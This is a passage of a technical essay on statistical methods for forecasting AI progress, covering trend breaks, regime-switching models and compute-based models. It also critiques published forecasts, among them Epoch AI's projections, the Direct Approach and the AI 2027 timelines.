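Fitting only recent data avoids averaging over different growth rates but leaves fewer points. If the 12-point example, with its scatter of 0.4 orders of magnitude, has a break at year 8, the last five points give the current growth rate with a standard error of 0.13. Using all 12 points reduces the standard error to 0.03, but the fitted slope is off by about two thirds of any change in growth rate. If growth rose from 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, the 12-point estimate would be 0.27 too low, and the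 five-point estimate would be clearly better. If growth rose only to 0.5, the 12-point estimate would be 0.07 too low, and its total error would be smaller than that of the five-point estimate. The two are equally accurate when the change is about 0.18.

Time-horizon forecasts depend more on the choice of window than on almost anything else. METR's data give a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Over three years, these rates multiply the time horizon by about 50, 330 and 1,000.

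Choosing the window after looking at the data also introduces bias. A forecaster who starts the fit where the points begin to climb will tend to pick a period in which chance also pushed them upward. Breaks that pass a statistical test are, on average, exaggerated by noise. Forecasters can guard against this by fixing a rule in advance, such as always fitting the last three years, or by reporting the growth rate for every reasonable starting date.

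A forecaster who doubts that a break is real can also choose at random between the long and the recent window in each run, as with competing curves. BIC can supply a starting weight. For the Capabilities Index, odds of 5.7 to 1 in favor of a break put 85% of the weight on the post-2024 rate, or 59% if the forecaster initially thought a straight line was four times as likely as a break. These weights cover only uncertainty about whether past growth changed, so the forecaster has to simulate future breaks separately.

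## Models that generate future trend breaks

To simulate future breaks, a forecaster has to decide how often they happen and what growth rate follows each one. Econometricians have built models in which growth switches among a few rates that have occurred before, and others in which every break brings a new rate. A forecaster can also model a cause of growth, such as spending on computation, and let the growth rate change with it.

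### Switching between known growth rates

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, modelled US output as a series whose average growth rate occasionally shifts, at times that the economist cannot observe directly. In its simplest form, the model is

y(t) − y(t−1) = g(s) + n(t),

where y is the logarithm of the quantity, n(t) is a random shock, and g(s) is the growth rate in the hidden state s. With two states, s is 1 or 2, and it changes at random from one period to the next:

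Prob(state j now, given state i in the previous period) = p_ij.

The probability of staying in state 1 is p₁₁, so an average spell in that state lasts 1/(1 − p₁₁) periods. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, illustrates the model with US expansions and recessions. Output grows by an average of 4.5% a year in expansions, and an expansion continues into the next quarter 95% of the time, so the average expansion lasts 20 quarters, or five years. These figures rely on the official recession dates, but fitting the model to output alone gives very similar figures.

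Because the state is hidden, the forecaster has to infer it with Bayes' rule. The forecaster multiplies the prior probability of each state by how likely the latest growth figure would be in that state, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a quantity grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year in its slow state and 0.8 in its fast state, with yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of 0.2. Observing growth of 0.75 in one year would then raise the probability of the fast state from 50% to 82%.

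Expected growth k periods ahead is

μ + (p₁₁ + p₂₂ − 1)^k · (ĝ − μ),

where ĝ is the average of the two growth rates weighted by the current probabilities of the states, and μ is the long-run average growth rate. If each state has a 90% chance of continuing for another year, μ is 0.6. A forecaster who is sure that growth is now fast would expect 6.7 orders of magnitude over the next ten years, compared with 8.0 if the fast rate were certain to last. The possible switches give this total a standard deviation of 1.3, before adding any yearly shocks.

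The underlying growth rate is still either 0.4 or 0.8 in every year of every run. The model can't simulate a stall at 0.1 or an acceleration to 1.2, because it only uses rates that the forecaster found in past data. Past data was an incomplete guide even for US output. The software company Estima notes that Hamilton's model fits data from 1951 to 1984 remarkably well but works less well on data up to 2000, because the years after 1982 contained only one fairly mild recession.

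Hamilton could estimate the switching probabilities because the postwar economy had gone into and out of recession several times. An AI series with one clear break from slow to fast growth contains no switch back. The model therefore fits best when the chance of leaving the fast state is zero, and it forecasts that the current growth rate will last forever. A forecaster who wants the model to produce future breaks has to choose the probability of leaving the fast state by judgment.

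### Drawing a new growth rate at each break

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, let each break start a regime that need not resemble any earlier one. In every period, the series either stays in its current regime or moves on to a new one. The parameters of each regime come from a common distribution. Applied to growth rates, this means

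g_j ~ Normal(b, B),

where g_j is the growth rate in regime j, b is the average across regimes and B is the variance between them. The data from all past regimes help to estimate b and B, and the lengths of those regimes help to estimate the chance of another break. If past regimes had similar growth rates, B is small and the next regime is fairly predictable. Hamilton's model is the special case in which new parameters come from a short list of possible values.

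Pesaran and colleagues forecast by considering every possible number and timing of future breaks before the date being forecast, and weighting the forecast for each case by its probability. They can also average over the number of past breaks, which is uncertain.

They tested the method on the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. They used data from 1947 to 1997, which contained six breaks, to forecast the rate for each of the next 60 months. The typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.00 to 2.06 points for three simpler methods, which used the whole record, the last five years, or the whole record with more weight on recent months.

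Interest rates fell sharply after 2000, probably because of another break. About two thirds of the time in 2001 and 2002, the actual rate was in the outer tenth of the distribution from a model without new breaks. It was never that far out in the distribution from Pesaran and colleagues' model. This is encouraging, but all 60 forecasts concern one series and start from the same month, so the result depends largely on a single fall in interest rates.

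In a broader test, *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series*, Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared eight models with breaks, including this one, and at least seven without on 60 US economic series. A break model gave the best point forecast one period ahead for 85% of the quarterly series and 67% of the monthly ones, although the improvement was usually under 5%. When they scored the whole forecast distribution, a model without breaks did best for about 80% of the quarterly series and nearly all the monthly ones. Most of these best-scoring models were simple ones fitted to a recent window of data. None of the average differences between the two groups was statistically significant.

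The score for the whole distribution is more relevant to a Monte Carlo model, which uses the spread as well as the centre. But Bauwens and colleagues forecast at most a year ahead, when a new break is unlikely and allowing for one mostly widens the distribution unnecessarily. Pesaran and colleagues found that allowing for new breaks helped most at long horizons, and AI forecasts often extend five or ten years ahead.

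### A ten-year forecast with one possible break

The 12-point example, which has a slope of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and a standard error of 0.033, shows how much uncertainty a possible break can add. Suppose breaks arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year, with at most one in the next ten years, and the slope after a break has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

Let R be the number of years left after the break, or zero if there is none. Growth over the ten years is then

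G = g·(10 − R) + g′·R,

where g is the current slope and g′ the new one. With a break rate of r, the average of R is

10 − (1 − e^(−10r))/r = 3.7 years.

Each of those years lowers expected growth by 0.2, so the total falls from 6.0 to 5.3 orders of magnitude. Its variance has three parts:

0.033²·E[(10 − R)²] + 0.25²·E[R²] + 0.2²·Var(R) = 0.06 + 1.65 + 0.52 = 2.23.

The standard deviation is therefore 1.5, up from 0.33 without breaks. Sampling error in the current slope accounts for less than 3% of the variance. About three quarters comes from not knowing the new slope, and the rest from not knowing when the break will happen.

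The distribution is also lopsided. In 37% of runs the trend doesn't break, and growth is close to 6.0 orders of magnitude. Growth in the other runs varies widely and is mostly lower. The 95% range is roughly 1.4 to 7.5 orders of magnitude, compared with 5.25 to 6.75 from the slope's sampling error alone.

A model that uses one average growth rate for the decade would draw that rate from this distribution divided by ten, which has a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.15. For a two-year forecast, the standard deviation of average growth would be only 0.08, because a break has less time to occur.

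### What one or two past breaks can establish

The break rate of 0.1 a year can be estimated from the historical record. Suppose the full record is 20 years long and contains two breaks, with the 12 points covering the time since the last one. The estimated rate is then 0.1 a year, and if breaks arrive independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.012 to 0.36. With only one break in the 20 years, the estimate is 0.05 and the interval is 0.0013 to 0.28.

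The table shows what these rates imply for growth over the next ten years, in orders of magnitude. In the last column, any number of breaks can occur, each with a new, independent slope.

| Breaks per year | Source of the rate | Chance of a break in ten years | Expected growth | Standard deviation, at most one break | Standard deviation, any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0013 | Low end, one past break | 1% | 6.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
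| 0.012 | Low end, two past breaks | 11% | 5.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | Estimate, one past break | 39% | 5.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | Estimate, two past breaks | 63% | 5.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.28 | High end, one past break | 94% | 4.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.36 | High end, two past breaks | 97% | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

With a single past break, the data are compatible with a standard deviation barely above the 0.33 from sampling error, but also with a standard deviation more than four times as large. Limiting the model to one future break matters little when the break rate is low. When the rate is high, the limit exaggerates the spread, because a series with several breaks passes through both fast and slow periods, which partly cancel out.

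Other series can help narrow the range. Bauwens and colleagues applied two break models to quarterly US data covering almost 53 years and found at most three breaks in any series, or about 0.06 a year. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, developed a test for breaks large enough to be worth modelling in a forecast. In a large set of economic series, they found such breaks much less often than existing tests suggest. A forecaster who counts every statistically detectable break may therefore set the rate too high. It is unclear, though, whether trends in AI progress break as rarely as those in economic series.

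The distribution of new slopes is even harder to estimate. Suppose the three regimes in the 20-year record had slopes of 0.12, 0.48 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.25, as in the example, but three values are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.13 to 1.6. A forecaster who treats the estimated mean and standard deviation as exact gets a 95% range of −0.1 to 0.9 for the next slope. Allowing for the uncertainty in both widens the range to −0.8 to 1.6. Most of that range is implausible for AI, so the forecaster has to narrow it using other information.

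The forecaster also has to decide where to centre the new slopes. Pesaran and colleagues centre them on the average of all past regimes, which is why expected growth falls in the example. Bauwens and colleagues also tested a model that centres each new slope on the previous one. With that choice and the same spread of 0.25, expected growth stays at 6.0 and the standard deviation is 1.3. The two choices differ in expected growth by 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about five. Growth has sped up twice in this record, and three slopes are too few to show whether it will now return to its average.

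Simulating trend breaks is better than assuming a break rate of zero, which the historical record contradicts. But the width of the resulting distribution depends mostly on the break rate and post-break slopes the forecaster chooses, and only slightly on the AI data.

### Letting growth follow computation

A forecaster who knows why growth might change can do better than drawing breaks at random. Hamilton's survey describes versions of the switching model in which the probability of a switch depends on other observed variables. Whitfill and colleagues more directly model the time horizon of AI systems as a result of computation, so slower growth in computation leads to slower growth in the time horizon.

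Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training computation C:

Y = F(A·C).

In the second, developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use an amount of computation E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ.

Here λ measures the return to more experiments. A positive β means that a given percentage gain becomes harder to achieve as algorithms improve.

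Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate is steady only if E^λ and A^β grow at the same pace, so in the long run

growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of E.

If efficiency grew more slowly than this, the ratio would rise, which would speed up efficiency growth. The opposite would happen if efficiency grew faster. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment takes only months while computation is growing quickly.

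They also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research computation, so that C and E grow at the same rate. The growth of the time horizon is then

growth of Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · growth of research computation,

where ε is the percentage rise in the time horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. Given the other assumptions, the steady growth of both the time horizon and computation from 2019 to 2025 means that ε must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of computation halves the growth of the time horizon.

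To check whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which used the same algorithms throughout. A single value of ε explained about 91% of the variation within families, over four orders of magnitude of computation. Adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its computation raised this to 95%. The largest models gained somewhat less than the common value of ε predicts. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and they do not regard two families as decisive evidence.

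### The projected slowdown

They projected future computation from OpenAI's own spending forecast up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that computation would grow after 2030 at the rate forecast for 2029 to 2030. On this path, OpenAI's computation grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that.

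AI systems then reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. For an 80% success rate on the same tasks, the delay is seven years. The delays increase with difficulty because developers reach easier milestones before the slowdown has had much effect. For example, suppose the growth rate halves three years from now. Each later year of progress on the old trend takes two years, so a milestone that was five years away arrives in seven years, and one that was seven years away arrives in eleven.

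If ε falls as computation grows, as results for the largest models in the two families suggest, the delays are longer. In a version of the model that allows for this, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

This forecast is a single scenario without a probability distribution, and Whitfill and colleagues call it mainly illustrative. To turn it into an input distribution, a forecaster has to sample many possible paths for computation and convert each one into a path for the time horizon. Uncertainty about a future trend break then becomes uncertainty about OpenAI's spending. That is easier to research because analysts can examine the revenue, financing and contracts that spending depends on, but OpenAI could still revise its plans.

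### If AI systems do the research

The proportional result holds only if computation is the sole limit on algorithmic research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms so effectively that progress accelerates without more hardware. In their main model, extra researchers, human or AI, have no effect.

They relax this assumption in an appendix by replacing E in the second equation with a mixture of experiments and research labour L:

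growth of A = (λ/β) · [(1 − α) · growth of E + α · growth of L].

The cited estimates for OpenAI are 0.67 for α, labour's share, and 0.95 for λ/β. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If that continues while compute growth halves, time-horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%, so adding human researchers offsets little of the slowdown.

AI systems that do research could have a much larger effect. If computation has been growing fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, and this rate halves to 0.35, the same estimates imply that research labour would have to grow 8.4-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold to keep the time horizon on its old trend. No company could hire that quickly, but AI labour could grow that fast because new hardware and better algorithms both let a developer run more AI researchers.

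If AI systems did all the research and their labour grew in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, a 1% gain in efficiency would add 1% more labour, which would eventually raise efficiency by another 0.95 × 0.67 = 0.64%, and so on. Each round would be smaller than the last, so this feedback would speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. If labour also grew with computation, the time horizon would eventually grow about a fifth faster than before the slowdown, even though computation was growing at half its former rate.

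If the product of the two estimates were above 1, each round would be larger than the last, and progress could accelerate even if computation did not grow. Tadepalli's central estimate is just above a similar threshold. The estimates for OpenAI come from a period when people did the research, so they may not apply when AI systems do it.

The same slowdown in computation could therefore halve the growth of the time horizon or leave it slightly faster than before, depending on how well AI labour can replace experiments. Forecasters can't settle this with data from 2019 to 2025, because computation and staff grew together and AI systems did little of the research. A Monte Carlo model can include both possibilities by drawing α, the degree of automation and the path of computation in each run. Experiments that vary research labour while holding computation fixed would inform those draws better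 than a longer record of the trend.

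## Published AI forecasts built on fitted trends

Whitfill and colleagues projected a single scenario, but several groups have published AI forecasts with full probability distributions. Each of these forecasts uses at least one trend fitted to data. For each one, the forecasters also had to choose numbers that no dataset supplies, such as how long the trend will last or how capable an AI system has to become. Where the two can be compared, these choices usually add much more spread to the forecast than sampling error does.

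### Epoch AI's 2022 projection of training computation

In 2022, Epoch AI projected the computation used to train the largest AI systems as far ahead as 2080. It started from two trends in its dataset of milestone systems, where training computation doubled every 20 months before deep learning and every six months afterward. Epoch AI assumed that growth would eventually return to the slower rate, because spending on computation can't outgrow the economy for long.

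Epoch AI estimated the two growth rates from data, resampling the systems from each era and refitting the trend lines for each of 10,000 simulated paths. It based the date of return to the slower trend, which it called the reversion date, on three scenarios for how quickly computing gets cheaper.

| Scenario | Years for the cost of computing to fall tenfold | Years the fast trend lasts | Weight |
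|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Middle of the road | 7 | 12 | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 | 18 | 0.05 |

With doubling times of six and 20 months, computation grows by about 8.6 orders of magnitude between 2022 and 2050 in the bearish scenario and 12.3 in the bullish one. The weights on these scenarios are Epoch AI's best guesses, and equal weights would raise the average by 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20.

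Epoch AI also reduced the sampling error on the older trend, because it considered the error bars too wide given how well established Moore's law is. It replaced each refitted slow rate with the geometric mean of that rate and the rate implied by a 20-month doubling time, which halves the sampling error on a logarithmic scale. This is reasonable for estimating how fast computation grew before 2010. But Epoch AI also thought that Moore's law might well break down within a few decades, which is a reason for a wider distribution of future rates.

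Two of the printed formulas don't match the description. The growth rate at time t is a weighted geometric mean of the fast and slow rates, and the weight on the fast rate is

w(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2·(R − 2022)²)),

where R is the reversion date. Epoch AI describes this weight as one half at the reversion date, but the formula gives exp(−½), or 0.61. The weight reaches one half 18% later, after 9.4 years instead of eight in the bearish scenario.

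The second discrepancy is potentially much larger. The printed formula for a simulated path multiplies the growth rate in year t by the number of years since 2022, as if that rate had applied throughout. It should instead add up each year's growth. In the bearish scenario, the printed formula gives 3.0 orders of magnitude of growth by 2030, while adding up yearly growth gives 4.1. The printed formula would also make growth almost stop around 2033 and then recover.

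The simulation appears not to have used this formula as printed. The published median rises by 2.8 orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2030, while the printed formula gives 1.3 in the bearish scenario and only 2.5 in the bullish one. Adding up yearly growth gives 2.3 to 2.8. Neither version explains why the published median doubles about every 13 months in the 2040s and 2050s instead of every 20. The code is therefore a better starting point than the printed formula for reusing the projection.

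### Cotra's biological anchors

Epoch AI compared its projection with Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which used comparisons with biology to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI. Epoch AI's median projection passes the middle of Cotra's requirements, about 10^34.4 operations, in August 2046, with a 95% interval from June 2039 to July 2060.

Cotra forecast computing prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency separately, and set the efficiency rates largely by judgment. Epoch AI replaced the first two forecasts with one fitted trend in training computation and left out algorithmic progress. This removed an input set by judgment, but it also means the 2046 date was calculated as if algorithms never improve. If algorithmic efficiency improved by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, it would rise by almost ten orders of magnitude by then.

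Cotra has since started from a fitted trend and adjusted it. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the long-run trend in January 2026 implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. If the only uncertainty were METR's 95% interval for the long-run doubling time, the range would be about 17 to 27 hours. Her interval is much wider, even though she intended it to contain only 60% of outcomes.

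### The Direct Approach model

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model estimates when developers will have enough effective compute to train transformative AI. It derives the compute requirement from an imagined test in which a judge reads text and tries to tell whether a human expert or an AI wrote it. The longer the AI goes undetected, the closer it is to doing an expert's work. The table lists the main inputs, with 80% intervals unless marked otherwise.

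| Input | Range | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth of algorithmic efficiency | 0.244–0.775 orders of magnitude a year | Trend in image recognition |
| Transfer multiplier from image recognition to transformative AI | 0.36–1.24 | Internal poll |
| Limit on total efficiency gains | 2.2–12 orders of magnitude | Internal poll |
| Growth of spending on training runs | 146–246% a year | Trend in training costs |
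| Largest share of world output spent on one run | 0.0137–1.46% | Tentative guess |
| Growth of chip performance | Projection for top GPUs | Trend in chip data |
| Extra gains from specialised chips | 0.04–0.25 orders of magnitude a year | Internal poll |
| Text a judge must read before detecting the AI | 2,000–222,000 tokens (short pieces of text) | Internal poll |
| How many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one | 9.84–290 (70% interval) | Internal poll |

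For the efficiency input, each run multiplies a baseline rate, centred on the 0.4 orders of magnitude a year that Erdil and Besiroglu found for image recognition, by a transfer multiplier based on a poll. The median multiplier is 0.66, which lowers the typical rate by about a third. The multiplier also accounts for slightly more than half of the variance in the product on a logarithmic scale, so the poll contributes more to the uncertainty than the trend estimate does. The 80% interval for the product is roughly 0.12 to 0.68 orders of magnitude a year.

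The requirement is even more uncertain. An ideal judge gains evidence from each token in proportion to the AI's avoidable error, which is L − E in the scaling law, so surviving a test ten times as long requires a tenfold smaller error. With the central exponents that Epoch AI used, 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, this takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more computation. The polled range for the length of the test therefore spreads the requirement over about 13 orders of magnitude. Because Epoch AI regarded the test as an upper bound, it then compressed the distribution by a factor of 5/7. It also reduced the probability of requirements that existing systems had already met. For comparison, the 80% interval for the baseline efficiency trend spans 5.3 orders of magnitude over ten years.

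The fitted spending trend also applies only until spending reaches a limit set by judgment. Epoch AI put the cost of the largest run in 2023 at $61 million. At the central growth rate, spending would reach the lower end of the range for that limit, about $16 billion, in around five years, and the upper end, $1.7 trillion, in around ten. After reaching the limit, spending depends on that limit and the growth of the world economy.

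Epoch AI moved its efficiency input from judgment to data, according to its published change log. The first version used an internal poll with an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75. On 31 July 2023, Epoch AI replaced the poll with an estimate based on image recognition, and in October it changed the interval from 0.21–0.65 to the current 0.244–0.775. The upper end of the interval was about twice the lower end in the poll and about three times the lower end in both trend-based versions, so the switch to data widened the input.

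The technical appendix still describes the old version. It gives the baseline as a normal distribution with mean 0.550 and standard deviation 0.156, and labels it an extrapolation from image recognition. The distribution's 80% interval is 0.35 to 0.75, the same as the discarded poll's. The appendix also keeps the old spending growth, with an interval of 34% to 91% a year.

That spending interval was based on the largest training runs. In October 2023, Epoch AI switched to the trend for all significant runs, which gave 146% to 246%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the choice of training runs mattered more than the sampling error in either trend. Someone who rebuilt the model from the appendix would project about one-twentieth as much spending after five years.

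With its published defaults, the model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050. The median is 2029 and the 80% interval runs from 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI presented these figures as the output of an extrapolation, not as its overall view.

### Counting models above a regulatory threshold

Some laws apply to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will pass such thresholds. Based on 1,000 runs, it gives a median of 165 models above 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 operations, the 90% interval is 45 to 148.

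The forecast first projects the total computation used for AI, then the share that goes to training released models, and then how developers divide that share between large and small models. The last step is best supported by data. From 2017 to 2023, models ten times as large received roughly 8 to 12.6 times as much computation in total, and the forecast draws from that range.

The estimate of growth in total computation depends more on judgment. The historical trend was 6.3-fold a year, while Dean forecast 3.4-fold based on chip production and data centres. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical trend, a choice they called subjective, and obtained an average of 4.1. They then added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

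This noise is too small to represent the disagreement between the two sources. The historical rate has a quarter of the weight in the average but lies more than four standard deviations above that average, so the simulation almost never produces it. If each run instead picked one of the two rates at random with the same weights, the standard deviation would be about 1.3. Over four years, 3.4-fold annual growth multiplies computation by 134, and 6.3-fold annual growth multiplies it by nearly 1,600.

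Forecasters also choose how to split computation between training and other uses. Dean expected training's share to fall to 20% by the end of 2027. Kumar and Manning considered that an aggressive scenario and used 30% for 2028, while another Epoch AI model uses 70%. For the largest model's share of training computation, Kumar and Manning extended the historical range of 10–50% down to 5%, because small shares strongly affect the result.

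As a check, they ran the forecasting model for 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts fell inside its 90% intervals. This is weaker evidence than a hindcast, because they used data from the same years to set the inputs. They also warn that their database leaves out many less prominent AI models, so the median is likely to be too low, and that the intervals don't account for this error.

### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

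*AI 2027* is a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind the scenario, estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do all the coding work of the company's best engineer much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of their two models extrapolates METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate. These are Lifland's inputs, with 80% intervals.

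| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes, with no uncertainty | METR's measurement |
| Time horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | Judgment |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judgment, informed by several fitted trends |
| Shape of growth | 45% exponential, 45% faster, 10% slower | Judgment |
| Change in each successive doubling time if growth isn't exponential | 10% | Judgment, with no uncertainty |
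| Time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Judgment, informed by price trends |

Even the doubling time is only partly fitted. Lifland and Jurkovic considered METR's estimates of seven months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months since 2024, along with an estimate of 2.5 months for a separate software test. They chose a value within this range and an interval wide enough to include all three estimates.

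With these central values, going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that is about six years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is about three years. The model's assumption that AI systems increasingly speed up AI research then shortens both figures.

Their second model, which Lifland preferred, starts from the date when AI systems match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to close several remaining gaps. The forecasters estimated most of these times by judgment. For the gap in working without outside feedback, Lifland combined several guesses into an interval of 0.8 to 45 months, with arithmetic help from an AI model.

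### The dispute over the curve

Two months later, titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) examined the method and code, and mainly criticized the faster-than-exponential curve. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period equal to the first doubling time divided by 0.1. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of its starting value or the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

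titotal also objected that the 10% had no stated justification and no uncertainty. This objection is important. For Lifland's central requirement, a 5% reduction per doubling would give a wait of 51 months and a 15% reduction would give 28. The fixed starting horizon, which titotal criticised too, matters much less. Halving it adds only one doubling, or 4.5 months.

titotal fitted two three-parameter formulas to METR's 11 points to show how little the data constrain the curve. The fits were almost equally good, but one gives an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other gives a horizon of a few months. Moss later found the same problem with more data and a more careful statistical model.

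The critique also ran the model backwards and found that its assumptions implied AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. titotal also found that the second model's simulation never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, because the forecasters had entered their own dates. Lifland replied that the fit had informed those dates, but Jurkovic's most likely date was well before the fitted range.

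Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo accepted some of the criticisms and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They maintained that the errors didn't overturn their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a commentary on the exchange, traces much of the disagreement to how closely a forecasting model has to match past data, and considers titotal's standard too strict in places. A model can miss some past points and still be useful if growth has changed, but a poor fit removes one reason to trust its curve. The other reasons to trust this curve were mostly arguments about which tasks ought to be difficult.

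Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after feedback from another critic, and published the effect of each change. None of the changes came from refitting METR's trend. The median for the time-horizon model moved from August 2027 to February 2029. Modelling diminishing returns to research added 13 months, and making faster-than-exponential growth more likely at longer horizons added five. Adding uncertainty to the 10% figure moved the median by only one month, although this doesn't measure the effect on the spread.

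Later, Lifland and Jurkovic reported a coding error that had made AI's modeled contribution to research grow too quickly. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code could give a speed-up of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. The error moved the median by about nine months. They also added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment, because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

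### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. It predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point. Its milestone is an automated coder, a system so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

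AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then shortened the forecast because of both new data and new judgments. Kokotajlo cut the median doubling time from 5.5 months to four and Lifland cut it to 4.5, mainly because of METR's revised task suite and results for newer models. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a simple exponential trend, the lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

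By August, the group wanted to rely less on time horizons, because it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other measures, company revenue and coding uplift, and gave uplift the most weight. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. In a simplified version of the uplift forecast, Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

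The data behind these numbers vary widely. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low, while Anthropic employees reported an average of 4. The wait would be 33 months starting from 1.2 and 13 months starting from 4. The employee surveys also implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after correcting for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of deference to two other researchers' impressions, which adds about six months to the wait.

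All three measures gave similar dates, which AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same forecasters chose the inputs for each measure. The group acknowledged that they might have favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

The forecasters then adjusted the model's output by hand. Lifland allowed for shortages of training data and unknown errors in the model. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and reduced it to 60%. The three forecasters' final distributions differ considerably even though they all used the same model.

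| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In November, the group revised its forecasts again in response to a METR assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from the assessment that AI was already speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even their most aggressive August distribution had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They kept the input distributions but used only the runs that matched the new estimate. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than an automated coder, was February 2027. The dates were later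 when they also required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

Filtering in this way is a legitimate use of new evidence, but it makes the forecast depend on the tails of the input distributions, which the forecasters had shaped largely by judgment. When the filter keeps fewer than one run in 25, the runs it keeps have unusual combinations of inputs. Lifland and colleagues therefore compared the result with several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

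### Sampling error's share of the spread

None of these forecasters published a full breakdown of how much output variance comes from sampling error and how much from judgment, but the AI 2027 inputs allow a rough estimate. METR's first 95% interval for the doubling time was 5.6 to 8.2 months, while Lifland and Jurkovic used an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. On a logarithmic scale, METR's sampling error accounts for about 4% of the variance of their doubling-time input. Its share of the variance in the total wait under exponential growth is below 3%, because the required time horizon is also uncertain. Uncertainty about the shape of the curve would reduce that share further.

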